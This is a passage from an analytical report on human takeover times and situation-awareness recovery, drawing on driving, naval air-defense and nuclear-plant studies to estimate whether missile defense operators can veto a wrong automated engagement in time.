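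Other experiments had similar results. Mok and colleagues (2015) gave drivers 2, 5 or 8 seconds before a hazard. Only a few of those with 2 seconds got past it safely, and the groups with 5 and 8 seconds did considerably better. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It’s about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, also found that drivers handled conflicts on the road more safely when the request came earlier. In a pooled analysis of 51 studies, shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking, sharper swerving and moderately more crashes. Urgent requests were associated with takeover times about 37 percent longer, which contradicts Zhang and colleagues, but both analyses found that people take longer to respond when they have more notice. The evidence for an effect of available time therefore looks stronger than the evidence for an effect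 of an urgent signal.

Drivers with plenty of notice mostly don't use it to understand the situation before they act. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2024), listed by Liang and colleagues, drivers took over after an average of 2.07 seconds with 3 seconds of notice, 2.98 with 7, 3.47 with 11 and 3.08 with 15. The last group had about 12 seconds left when they took control. Taking over early is sensible in a car, because a driver can hold the wheel, keep looking, and correct a small steering movement a moment later. But once an operator approves a shot, the only correction available is to abort it.

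Liang and colleagues also calculated how much notice the experimenters recommended giving drivers. On average, it was 6 seconds longer than the takeover time, which was about 2.65 seconds. So in the experimenters' judgment, drivers need more than twice as long after their first response as before it. According to the review, too much notice can also do harm, because a driver who sees no problem may treat the request as a false alarm. The evidence for this harm concerns comfort and efficiency more than crashes.

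### Reconstructing the traffic

Drivers commonly get seven seconds' notice before they must take over, but Gold and colleagues found that drivers with this much notice still had low situation awareness. To measure how long people take to gain that awareness, Lu and colleagues ran an experiment that involved no driving.

Their 34 participants watched 24 animated clips, seen from a car in the middle lane of a three-lane road with four or six other cars around it. Each clip lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. When the screen went black, participants placed the other cars on an overhead plan of the road and marked each as slower than, faster than or as fast as their own. The researchers compared these answers with the true positions and speeds. Two groups saw clips with identical endings but different starting points, so the better results from the longer clip could not be due to an easier final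 scene.

People could tell which lane a car was in from a clip of about 3 seconds. Their counts of the cars improved with clip length up to 7 seconds, and they placed the cars more accurately with clips up to 12 seconds, after which there was no significant improvement. Their judgments of relative speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds. The longest clip was 20 seconds, so the experiment does not show where that improvement would have stopped.

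This order makes sense, because a person has to find a car before watching how it moves. Eye tracking on 21 of the participants fits that explanation. In the first few seconds they divided their attention about equally between the mirrors and the road ahead, and later they glanced at the mirrors less often. In Endsley's three levels, the cars' positions belong to perception, while their speed is part of the information needed for projection. The experiment did not test understanding, the level in between, because participants did not have to work out which car was dangerous or decide what to do about it.

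The researchers tested no viewing times between 3 and 7 seconds, so the count of cars may have leveled off before 7 seconds. The answers may also still have been wrong at 7 and 12 seconds, because leveling off means only that more viewing time brought no improvement detectable in a group of this size.

It is hard to tell whether the times are too short or too long for a real driver. The participants were young people at an engineering university, who tend to have good spatial skills. They had no other task to interrupt, they knew what they would be asked, and none of the cars changed speed or lane. Lu and colleagues therefore thought they might have underestimated the time people need. But the times could also be too long, because participants had to account for every car, including those behind them that a driver could often ignore, and may have forgotten some positions while filling in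 the plan.

Participants rated whether each clip had been long enough. Those who felt they had had enough time did not reconstruct the traffic significantly better than those who felt rushed, so people's sense that they are ready is weak evidence that they are.

### Noticing what might go wrong

A driver has to notice the car that matters but doesn't need to know where every car is. Some researchers therefore use an eye tracker to record whether drivers look in time at latent hazards, which are places where a danger could be developing, such as a spot from which a pedestrian might step into the road. This comes closer to measuring understanding than the reconstruction task does, since people have little reason to look at an empty spot unless they realize that something could come out of it.

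In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016), Samuel and colleagues compared drivers who stayed in control throughout with drivers who resumed control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard appeared. Before resuming control, the second group had spent more than a minute on a task inside the car and had been told not to look at the road. Drivers who stayed in control detected nearly 40 percent more hazards than those who resumed control 4 seconds before the hazard. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to close the gap.

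That is probably the most useful single figure in this literature because it has a clear standard, the awareness of someone who never stopped driving. It is still approximate, and the true threshold could lie anywhere between 6 and 8 seconds. Matching drivers in full control also doesn't amount to complete awareness, since they miss hazards too, and a glance in the right direction doesn't prove that a driver understood what was there.

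In another simulator experiment, fifty drivers played a game on a tablet while the car drove, and received a request either 4 or 6 seconds before they had to take the wheel. Those given 4 seconds looked at 29 percent of the latent hazards, and those given 6 seconds looked at 47 percent, so even the group with more time missed most of them. No group drove manually throughout, so the experiment does not show how many hazards an attentive driver would have spotted. Individuals also varied widely, and some drivers with 4 seconds will have done better than some with 6.

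All of these drivers had been looking elsewhere, but a missile operator's job is to watch the automation. In Merat and Jamson (2009), *Is drivers’ situation awareness influenced by a highly automated driving scenario?*, 39 people drove one stretch of a simulated road themselves and supervised the automation on another. Three times on each stretch, the car in front braked hard for a reason that had been visible for about 3 seconds, such as changing traffic lights. People braked 0.4 seconds after the car in front when they were driving and 1.9 seconds after it when they were supervising. When the cause was a vehicle pulling out of a side road, almost all of the supervisors braked only after an alarm had sounded.

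Lost awareness explains some of that 1.5-second difference but probably not all of it. The supervisors had their feet off the pedals, which delays a response even when the driver is fully aware. They had also learned during practice that an alarm would sound if the automation could not cope, and some may have waited for it. Merat and Jamson suspected that the supervisors trusted the system too much.

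### The 20-second and 40-second figures

The most widely quoted range comes from the U.K. Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), which draws on earlier literature to put the time people need to take over with sufficient awareness at roughly 3 to 20 seconds. The lower figure is an average response time, attributed to Eriksson and Stanton, while the upper figure is the time Lu and colleagues' participants needed to judge relative speeds. The lower figure is therefore much too short as an estimate of how long people need to regain awareness.

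The same literature review mentions that drivers in simulators typically feel secure enough to take over after about 12 seconds. That number comes from a pilot study, described by Lu and colleagues, in which seven people watched video clips and pressed the space bar when they thought they could safely take control. The number deserves little weight because people judged their own readiness so poorly in the main experiment.

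People also cite an even longer figure, 40 seconds. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analyzed data from 37 experienced drivers in a moving simulator. The car handed back control after a fixed six minutes in one condition, and whenever the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds in the other. In both conditions, drivers made few steering corrections for about 10 seconds, then a burst of them, and their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds.

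These 40 seconds mainly measure how long drivers take to steer smoothly, which has no counterpart in missile defense. The eye-tracking results from the same experiment are more relevant. When the automation switched off because drivers had looked away, they took 15 to 20 seconds to return their attention to the road, and it kept wandering for some time afterward. Drivers in the fixed condition, who could expect the handover, kept their eyes on the road more steadily. But this measure only tracks where drivers look, so a driver scanning the mirrors to build up a picture of the traffic would score badly.

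The evidence suggests that people need about 7 to 12 seconds to form a simple picture of their surroundings, and they may need 20 seconds or more to make a judgment that depends on how fast things are moving. Each figure comes from very few experiments, so both are far less certain than the 2.72-second average for a first response.

### Experiments since 2025

The Department for Transport's report also includes a new experiment with 97 people in simulators at two universities. During drives of 2 to 4 minutes, they watched films, played Tetris, read magazines, solved puzzles, drank water or pretended to eat popcorn. When asked to take over, they had up to 30 seconds to do so, as soon as they felt ready and safe. The rules for the first self-driving system approved in Britain give drivers 10 seconds, after which the car brings itself to a stop. Many participants responded quickly, but some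 took longer than 10 seconds, and even putting the lid back on a pen could delay a participant.

Some quick takeovers were poor because people with phones often kept watching the film or playing the game as they began to drive, which made their takeover times short but left their attention divided. Participants of all kinds rarely checked their mirrors after the request and looked mostly at the road and the speedometer. The instruction to take over when it felt safe was vague, as the report acknowledges, and one site stopped timing when the driver touched the controls, while the other stopped when the driver announced "Ready to drive." The exact times are therefore less informative than the participants' behavior.

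*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) tests more directly whether drivers who respond faster also understand the situation better. Drivers with higher situation awareness moved their eyes to the road and switched modes sooner. But awareness did little to explain their takeover times once the analysis accounted for spare mental capacity, the attention a driver has left over. If that holds more generally, takeover time is poor evidence of whether a driver understood the situation.

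Other recent experiments mostly use the established design and give 4 to 12 seconds of notice. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (2026) allowed 5 seconds, because earlier research had found this enough to initiate a response, and measured reaction time up to the moment the driver pressed a button. *Highly automated driving* (2025), which relates success to attention and executive abilities, allowed 8 seconds. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) compared 4, 8 and 12 seconds in 37 people and recorded eye movements and brain activity to track changes in awareness. Such measurements could eventually replace the awkward method of stopping the simulation to ask questions.

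However, these studies still have the older weakness that participants know what is coming. In *Your Interface, Your Control*, a countdown showed them the time left. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant completed nine takeovers with 7 seconds of notice, and every request came within a minute after the automation started. They hardly had time to lose track of the road, and by the ninth request they had had plenty of practice.

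The content of the takeover request also matters. *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* (2026) cites research in which more information about the hazard improved drivers' awareness, as measured by eye movements, and a cue showing the required action made them respond faster. Action cues may widen the gap between acting and understanding, since a driver can follow them without knowing why.

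Cars on the road sometimes give far less notice than the simulators do. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports tests of two real vehicles in situations that their automation could not handle. One warned the driver an average of 0.56 seconds before drifting out of its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. The study compares these times with the 2.72-second average, which it treats as the minimum for a safe takeover. That minimum is low, because many drivers need longer than the average, and the average measures only the time to a driver's first movement. Yet both warning times were shorter than even the fastest average in Zhang and colleagues' collection, which was 0.69 seconds.

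## How far do those figures apply to trained crews at weapons consoles?

There appear to be no public measurements of how long a real air defense crew takes to notice and correct a wrong automated engagement. Driving experiments are a substitute, and missile operators differ from drivers in ways that could make the times shorter or longer. The closest evidence comes from laboratory simulations of naval air warfare, but the timings in that evidence come from civilians.

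### Where a crew has the advantage

Much of a driver's delay comes from physical steps such as putting down a phone, looking up from a film and finding the pedals, rather than from understanding the situation. A missile operator is already sitting in front of the right screen and acts by pressing a switch. That probably saves a second or two of takeover time, but it does little to shorten awareness recovery time.

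The driving figures almost certainly overstate how long a console operator needs to judge how a track is moving. Drivers took longest to judge relative speed, up to 20 seconds, because they had to watch the other cars move. An operator can read a track's speed, height and heading as numbers, and can call up its flight history, whereas a driver who has looked away cannot review what happened on the road.

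Experts also recognize situations instead of working them out from scratch. Some of the best evidence comes from Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, a research program the U.S. Navy set up after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that when officers in a ship's combat center assessed a situation, they were trying to match events to something they had seen before in 87 percent of their information exchanges and constructing a new explanation in 12 percent. When they chose what to do, 94 percent of their choices came from recognizing which tactic the rules of engagement called for.

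Matching a track to a familiar pattern is fast, but it suits ordinary cases. If the software has labeled a friendly aircraft as a missile, an operator may match the track to the usual missile pattern and quickly reach the wrong answer.

A crew can also divide the work. In Patriot's cabin, one person can question headquarters while another watches the track. But they lose some of the time this saves because they have to tell each other what they have found. In the Navy's tests, about a fifth of the voice messages served to clear up uncertainty, for example about a track's position or speed.

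In *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) gave 32 people the same traffic-reconstruction task as in the earlier driving study, but with a stationary car blocking the lane ahead in some clips. The researchers thought this hazard might help people rebuild the scene, because people remember meaningful scenes better, as chess experts do with positions from real games. It made no major difference, except in the 1-second clips, where people did worse, presumably because they stared at the obstacle and skipped the mirror.

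But in the same experiment, how well participants rebuilt the traffic was only weakly to moderately related to whether they chose the right maneuver. A person can sometimes make the right decision about one object without an accurate picture of all the others. This is encouraging for missile crews, because an operator often has only one doubtful track to judge.

### What expert teams lost track of

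The Navy's officers were highly experienced but still lost situation awareness at times. They confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, remembered a descending aircraft as climbing, or attached one track's earlier behavior to another. Some kept their first assessment of a threat for the whole scenario, whatever they learned later. Morrison and colleagues linked many of these errors to limits of memory and shared attention, and reported that time pressure and ambiguous information made biased decisions more common.

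Drivers rarely face this kind of confusion, because they can recognize a truck at a glance and usually find it again after looking away. On an air defense display, unknown aircraft share a symbol and differ mainly in their numbers and positions. Identity is often the hardest thing for a missile crew to establish, and it may depend on information that is not on the screen, such as a flight plan or a report from another unit. Even a skilled crew must wait for an answer if it has to ask somebody, as the Iron Dome officer Kisilov did.

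The Navy program also tested whether a better display would help. Eight expert teams took part, each centered on a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, who together make the ship's air defense decisions. Each team played four crowded, ambiguous peacekeeping scenarios, two with the normal displays alone and two with a prototype added. The prototype showed each track's recent path, the actions due under the rules of engagement and a summary of critical data.

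With the prototype, the teams identified significantly more of the tracks that independent experts considered critical in the early and middle parts of a scenario. They were also more likely to take defensive action in time. By the end of a scenario, the difference in identifying tracks had disappeared, perhaps because the dangerous tracks had become obvious. The prototype mostly rearranged data that the ship's systems already held, so even expert teams had been overlooking available information. The researchers checked awareness only at set moments, so they did not measure how many seconds a team needed to regain it.

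### Catching up after an interruption

Experiments on interruptions do provide times in seconds. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005) had 35 members of the public monitor a map resembling the Persian Gulf, with about 50 aircraft on it at a time. They had to report significant changes, such as when an unknown aircraft descended suddenly, sped up, or crossed a range ring on its way toward their ship. They reported each change by selecting the aircraft and then the attribute that had changed.

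Each 15-minute scenario contained about 36 such changes. The screen went blank five times per scenario, for 30 or 120 seconds each time, while the aircraft kept moving. A signal sounded 10 seconds before the picture returned. The researchers counted only the time during which a change was visible, so the blank time itself did not add to the result.

| Display | Average time to report a change seen live | Average time to report a change made during an interruption |
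|---|---|---|
| Map and data window only | 17 s | 23 s |
| Same, with high-speed replay | 22 s | 32 s |
| Same, with a list of recent changes | 1 s | 10 s |

With the basic display, people took 17 seconds even when they had been watching all along, and the interruption added only 6 seconds. Most of the delay therefore came from the difficulty of spotting one change among 50 aircraft, so a crew member who never looks away can still be slow.

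The averages also leave out the changes that participants missed, generally those they had not reported within three minutes. In *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006), people without a special display missed 30 percent of live changes and up to 48 percent of those made during interruptions. The published driving averages have a similar flaw.

It is hard to say how a trained crew would compare. The researchers divided the 35 participants among five displays, so each average comes from about seven people, who had practiced for only 15 minutes. Professionals would presumably be faster. But about half the changes were range-ring crossings, which are easy to infer from the map, and participants took longer on the others. The aircraft also flew at no more than 560 miles per hour.

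Above all, the task ended when the participant named what had changed. St. John and Smallman divide recovery into four stages: preparing before the interruption, remembering what one was doing, detecting what has changed, and working out what the changes mean and what to do about them. The 17 and 23 seconds mostly measure detection. Deciding whether the aircraft is hostile would take more time.

The list of recent changes was by far the best aid. A computer detected each significant change and logged it in a table. Selecting a row highlighted the aircraft on the map. People using the list missed none of these changes. Much of their 10-second average after an interruption was probably waiting time, because several changes had piled up. If they worked through the list at a steady pace, they needed three or four seconds per change.

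The one-second figure for live changes is less credible. St. John and colleagues also report that the list made responses 57 percent faster overall, which implies an average of about 8 seconds. But at most half of the changes happened during interruptions, so if those took 10 seconds and live changes took 1, the average would be no more than about 5.5 seconds.

People were slower with the replay than with no aid, yet they used it more than 30 times per scenario when there were only five interruptions. A simpler aid marked each changed aircraft with a red triangle. With it, people missed few changes but made more errors than with any other display, because they often had to guess how a marked aircraft had changed. An alarm on a missile console could have the same weakness if it draws the operator to a track without showing what is wrong with it.

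Even the list works only under some conditions. Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting dynamic change detection*, built it into a simulation in which people had several radar tasks to do while defending their ship, and it made them more likely to miss changes. The 10-second result is therefore a favorable case, because those participants only had to look for changes.

### Nobody asks the operator to take over

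Most of the driving times start with a takeover request. The nearest equivalent at a Patriot console is the need to approve a shot in semi-automatic mode, but the display looks the same whether the software has classified the track correctly or not. Automatic mode lacks even that prompt. Software that has mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile has detected no fault, so it has no reason to raise an alarm, and the operator has to notice the error unprompted. An informed veto in automatic mode is possible only if

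noticing time + awareness recovery time + time to decide and act ≤ available time.

A takeover request almost eliminates the time needed to notice a problem. It may save more time at a weapons console than in the driving experiments, where people who received a request were only about half a second faster than those who did not. A driver without a request can usually see the obstacle through the windshield, but a wrongly classified track looks like any other track on the display.

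Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, explain why people who supervise automation notice failures late. Their attention can fade, they can trust the automation too much, and they are less aware of a system's state when they are not controlling it themselves. Automation can also mask a failure. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine, so the pilots did not notice the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft fell thousands of feet before the pilots recovered it.

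Patriot operators had even less reason to look for errors. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that operational tests had shown the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but this information did not reach operator training. (MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting equipment to its users.) Major General Vane complained of operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation." An operator who has never heard that the classification can be wrong will probably not spend scarce seconds checking it.

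More accurate software may increase automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a research review that found more of this bias when the automation was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy varied. A crew that has seen a thousand correct classifications has little reason to suspect the next one. Even so, the benefit of fewer errors may well outweigh the lower chance of catching each one.

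The study compares cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, with the general public to test the hypothesis that cadets are more prone to automation bias, partly because officers may lack the technical background to understand how AI fails. It covers military decision aids in general and does not measure response times. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how fast an air defense operator corrects an AI decision aid.

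### Staying involved before the failure

How quickly people recover also depends on what they were doing before the automation failed. In a 1995 experiment, an expert system took over part of a navigation task and then broke down. Participants with lower situation awareness took longer to decide what to do next. Participants who had kept more control lost less awareness, probably because making a decision requires more active thought than watching a computer make it.

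Kaber and Endsley tested ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. Thirty students had to eliminate colored boxes before they reached the center of a screen, a task with some resemblance to missile defense. In the runs that simulated failures, control returned to the students three times, for a minute each time. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) apparently describes the same experiment. While the automation worked, students did best when the computer carried out their decisions. After a failure, students recovered worse if they had not been carrying out the task themselves. When the computer selected the option, students had a lower workload and higher situation awareness, so automation does not always reduce awareness.

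The combined results of eighteen experiments that compared two or more degrees of automation show the same trade-off. On average, more automation went with better performance while the system worked (a rank correlation of 0.51) and worse performance when people had to take the task back (−0.34). Awareness also tended to fall (−0.29), although four of the eleven experiments that measured it found no effect and two found an improvement. Recovery suffered most when the automation went beyond analyzing information to selecting the action (−0.90). That figure comes from only two experiments, but it matters here because Patriot's software selects engagements as well as classifying tracks.

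Expertise does not clearly protect people from this effect. Most of the 18 experiments used students, and the three that used experts showed no noticeably different pattern. But three experiments are too few to settle the matter, and in one of them, on air traffic control, the degree of automation made no difference to recovery. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) also offers some evidence from a task closer to weapons control. Twelve professional pilots flew simulated missions in which a computer located and identified the target. They responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they kept the final decision to release the weapon than when the computer did everything.

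This favors semi-automatic mode, but only if operators make decisions instead of approving every recommendation. In the boxes experiment, the computer handed control back openly, so even these recovery results don't include the time a missile operator would need to notice the failure.

### What range the evidence supports

An alert operator who already doubts one track and has the relevant information on the screen might need 5 to 10 seconds to understand that track well enough to judge it. Ten seconds fits the change-list result and the 7 to 12 seconds drivers take to form a simple picture of their surroundings. Five seconds is a guess that allows for the operator's training and for having only one track to consider, and no experiment has confirmed it.

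For an operator who has to find the problem on a crowded display without help, 15 to 25 seconds is a better estimate. It is based on a few civilians, counts only the cases in which they found the change, and excludes the time needed to decide whether to shoot. Training would shorten the total and that decision would lengthen it, but nobody has publicly measured by how much. Calling headquarters or another unit adds the time it takes to get an answer.

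The Israeli officers recalled deciding within 10 to 45 seconds, which is consistent with both ranges. But the decisions they described were to approve shots at real threats, which is easier than discovering that the system has selected the wrong target.

When the system is in automatic mode and the operator has no prompt or prior suspicion, the evidence does not support any upper limit on takeover time. Participants in the naval experiment knew that changes were coming about every 25 seconds and had no other task than to find them, yet without an aid they missed almost a third of those that happened in front of them. A Patriot operator, by contrast, may wait months for a single misclassified track.

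## What are the odds of a correct takeover before the deadline?

An operator who typically needs 7 seconds to judge a track will sometimes need 4 and sometimes 15, so comparing a typical time with a deadline doesn't settle whether a takeover will succeed. It is better to treat the takeover as a race against the deadline and ask how often the operator wins it with the right answer:

chance of a correct takeover = P(noticing + understanding + deciding + acting ≤ available time) × P(the judgment is right).

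P stands for probability, and the second factor counts only the judgments that the operator finishes in time.

Engineers who study nuclear power plants separate the two factors in the same way. *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (Chang, 2024) describes a U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) method that assigns one error probability to a crew running out of time and another to a crew responding wrongly. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* divides an action into detection, understanding, decisionmaking, execution and coordination between teams. The first four match the stages of the race, and the fifth matters when a missile crew has to call headquarters.

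According to *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (Jefferson, Coles and colleagues, 2024), the nuclear method adds the two error probabilities. This works when both are small. But if a missile crew ran out of time in 72 percent of cases and misjudged 40 percent of the rest, the sum would be 112 percent. Multiplying the chances of success instead gives a chance of a correct takeover in time of 0.28 × 0.60, or about 17 percent.

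### Why averages mislead

Response times are lopsided. Nobody can take less than zero seconds, but an operator who looks at the wrong track first can take several times as long as usual. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. Chang reports that it generally fitted the response times of nuclear control-room crews better than other distributions did. It has two parameters, a median and a spread σ, and the chance of finishing within *t* seconds is

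Φ(ln(*t* / median) / σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

As an illustration, if the spread is 0.5 and the median is 20 seconds, about two-thirds of attempts take between 12 and 33 seconds, and one in twenty takes more than 45. The slow attempts raise the mean to nearly 23 seconds. If a designer allowed exactly the mean time, operators would still miss the deadline in 40 percent of attempts.

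Two median times roughly cover the evidence on human operators: 7 seconds for an alert operator who already doubts the track, and 20 seconds for one who has to find the problem on a crowded display.

| Available time | Chance of finishing, median 7 s | Chance of finishing, median 20 s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 25% | 0.3% |
| 10 s | 76% | 8% |
| 15 s | 94% | 28% |
| 30 s | 99.8% | 79% |

Extra seconds help most when the deadline is close to the operator's median takeover time. Going from 15 to 30 seconds only slightly improves the alert operator's chance of a correct takeover but almost triples the other operator's.

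### Which defenses leave enough time

Call a case out of reach if the operator would finish in time in fewer than 10 percent of attempts, comfortable if in more than 90 percent, and marginal in between. The estimated timelines then sort as follows:

| Case and available time | Median 7 s | Median 20 s |
|---|---|---|
| Trophy, rocket from 200 m (none) | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| Aegis, supersonic sea-skimming missile (2 s) | Out of reach, 0.6% | Out of reach, practically zero |
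| Iron Dome, rocket at a border town (7 s) | Marginal, 50% | Out of reach, 2% |
| C-RAM gun, mortar bomb (11 s) | Marginal, 82% | Marginal, 12% |
| Iron Dome, rockets at Eilat (15 s) | Comfortable, 94% | Marginal, 28% |
| Patriot, ballistic missile (30 s) | Comfortable, 99.8% | Marginal, 79% |
| Aegis, subsonic sea-skimming missile (40 s) | Comfortable, over 99.9% | Comfortable, 92% |
| Patriot, aircraft seen at 100 km (almost 5 min) | Comfortable | Comfortable |

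"Comfortable" describes only the time available. A 92 percent chance of finishing in time still leaves an 8 percent chance of being too late, which is a serious risk if the target is a friendly aircraft. In automatic mode, the operator may also have less time than the table shows.

The top and bottom rows are fairly safe. Even an operator with a median of 4 seconds, faster than any evidence supports, would beat a 2-second deadline only 8 percent of the time. The middle rows are much less certain. The public estimates of available time are too imprecise to distinguish 15 seconds from 25, and over that range the slower operator's chance rises from 28 to 67 percent. The median matters just as much. With 30 seconds available, the chance is 92 percent for a median of 15 seconds and 64 percent for a median of 25, and the evidence on human performance is consistent with either.

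### Changing the other assumptions

The spread of 0.5 may be too narrow. Chang reports that in the nuclear data, the 95th-percentile crew time could be as much as six times the median for short tasks, while a factor of two looked reasonable for long ones. Those ratios correspond to spreads of about 1.09 and 0.42. However, "short" in that data means less than about 20 minutes.

With a spread of 1.09, the alert operator's chance of meeting a 15-second deadline drops from 94 to 76 percent. The slower operator's chance of meeting a 5-second deadline rises from 0.3 to 10 percent, because a wider spread produces more unusually fast attempts as well as more slow ones. The narrower spread of 0.42 changes these two chances little, to 96 and 0.05 percent.

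Available time varies too. Jefferson and colleagues warn that single figures can hide the risk from this variation, and they want analysts to use a full distribution for both times. If the available time is also lognormal, with a median of 15 seconds and a spread of 0.5, the alert operator's chance falls from 94 to 86 percent.

The second factor, the chance that the judgment is right, also depends on time. *Modelling the Dynamics of Driver Situation Awareness in Automated Driving* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2017) fitted a curve to the experiment in which people watched traffic clips and then placed the cars on a plan. On that curve, the error in the number of cars is about 16 percent after 1 second, 9 percent after 3 and 6 percent after 7, before leveling off at 5 percent. With six cars on the road instead of four, the error fell more slowly and leveled off at 7 percent instead of 2.

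Counting cars is far easier than deciding whether an aircraft is hostile, but time probably affects accuracy in a similar way in both tasks. An operator who hurries to beat the deadline loses some accuracy, and beyond a certain point more time stops helping. The remaining error could be large when the software has mislabeled a friendly aircraft, because the display the operator is studying may be wrong.

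The lognormal curve also doesn't account for operators who never notice the problem. In the naval monitoring experiment, people without an aid missed 30 percent of changes. Suppose a Patriot operator with 30 seconds notices 70 percent of wrong engagements, finishes in time in 79 percent of those cases, and judges correctly in 90 percent of the cases finished in time. The chance of a correct takeover would be 0.70 × 0.79 × 0.90, or about 50 percent.

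Nuclear crews have a similar weakness. Chang reports that crews in training simulators missed signals mostly because detection relied on their own awareness instead of a procedure requiring them to look. In one exercise, one of 14 crews overlooked a tripped pump, even though no other alarms had been showing just before. An operator watching for a misclassified track depends on the same kind of awareness.

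### What nuclear plants learned from the same model

For decades, nuclear analysts have used time-reliability curves to estimate whether a crew will diagnose a problem in time. Each curve shows the probability that the crew has still not done so a given time after the first sign of trouble. In *HRA-Methodology Comparison on a Practical, Realistic-NPP Model Implementation*, Kancev and Hausherr (2025) compare two versions at the Swiss plant where they work. The older one, THERP, offers generic curves. On the lowest of them, a crew with 40 minutes fails to make the diagnosis once in 10,000 times. The other, HCR/ORE, uses the same calculation as the one above, with a lognormal curve whose median and spread are ideally measured on the plant's own simulator.

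Analysts using HCR/ORE multiply the median response time by 1.44 for insufficient experience, 1.44 for a serious emergency and 1.78 for a poor interface. Nobody has shown that these factors hold at a missile console, but if they did, all three together would stretch a 7-second median to 26 seconds. Kancev and Hausherr also list a 28 percent reduction for operators with a vigilance problem. That is probably a sign error, since it would make these operators faster than attentive ones.

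The curves have well-known weaknesses. THERP is based on judgment and sparse data, largely from the 1960s and mostly from outside the nuclear industry. The simulator data behind HCR/ORE are not public. The most serious problem for missile defense is that HCR/ORE covers only crews that fail to respond, not crews that respond wrongly. It in effect assumes that any crew will reach the right diagnosis given enough time, but a crew that trusts a false label may never do so.

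The choice of curve also changes the estimated odds substantially. Kancev and Hausherr switched from THERP to HCR/ORE for the diagnosis part of 25 operator actions. The error probability of one action rose from 0.45 to 5.3 percent, while another fell from 1.4 to 0.34 percent. The plant's estimated frequency of core damage fell by about a third, although the plant and its crews had not changed. An earlier case study, *A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model* (1990), found that times from a full-scale simulator agreed with the model's basic framework, but the results were very sensitive to how the analyst classified the crew's behavior.

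Most of this work covers tasks that take minutes. Typical diagnosis times in the Swiss study range from just over 1 minute to almost 2 hours. The NRC has applied its method to a "confined space" scenario with 60 seconds available, so analysts can do the calculation for short deadlines. But the NRC used a normal distribution in that scenario, and how much human times vary on a scale of 10 or 15 seconds is still a guess.

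There is even less evidence for missile defense. Jones and colleagues simulated their 17-step engagement against a single threat, but they derived the step times from the deadline instead of measuring them, and varied each by only 10 percent either way. In their middle scenario, with almost ten minutes available, they first assigned automation by each step's risk and lost all 1,000 runs. They then raised the automation of six steps and won all 1,000. One of the six was checking whether friendly forces were nearby, which they had rated as high risk and wanted to leave to a person.

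The jump from 0 to 100 percent mostly reflects the narrow variation assumed in the simulation. Real crews would sometimes meet the deadline and sometimes miss it on either side of that threshold. The simulation does show which human decisions designers will feel pressure to automate first.

### When tracks arrive faster than a person can judge them

Each race so far has had one track and one operator with nothing else to do. In a salvo, the operator starts judging the second track late because they are still judging the first. Suppose a track appears every 5 seconds and each takes 8 seconds to judge, close to the mean for the alert operator. Each track then waits 3 seconds longer than the one before. If the deadline for each track is 30 seconds after it appears, the operator finishes the eighth with 1 second to spare and the ninth 2 seconds late. The operator falls another 3 seconds behind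 with each further track, unless they skip some.

In general, the backlog grows when the interval between tracks is shorter than the operator's average time to judge one. A more skilled operator can handle a faster rate but still has a limit. Someone who needs only 4 seconds per track can keep up when tracks arrive every 5 seconds, but falls behind when they arrive every 3.

An operator who keeps up on average can still fall behind, because tracks bunch together and some take unusually long. If tracks arrive at random, 10 seconds apart on average, and each takes 8 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 4, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 20 seconds once the raid has gone on for a while. With 30 seconds available, the operator would have 10 left on average when starting on a track. A second operator roughly doubles the number of tracks the cabin can handle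 per minute, if the two don't have to consult each other.

Automatic mode shortens the queue because the operator no longer has to approve every shot, but an operator who wants to veto a shot still has to understand it first. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* models how many drones one person can supervise, and finds that the time this takes matters even when the system acts unless someone objects. Waiting caused by lost situation awareness cut the operator's capacity by 36 percent compared with a model that had no waiting. The figure won't transfer exactly from drones to missiles, but operators evidently still need time to catch up when the system acts by default.

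### When the machine should hold the authority

If a person will probably be too late, it may be better for the machine to decide. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, analyzed this problem for a pilot whose engine seems to fail during takeoff. The pilot should brake if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, but above it should take off and return for an emergency landing. The pilot has only 1 or 2 seconds to recognize the alert, analyze the situation, decide and pull back the throttles.

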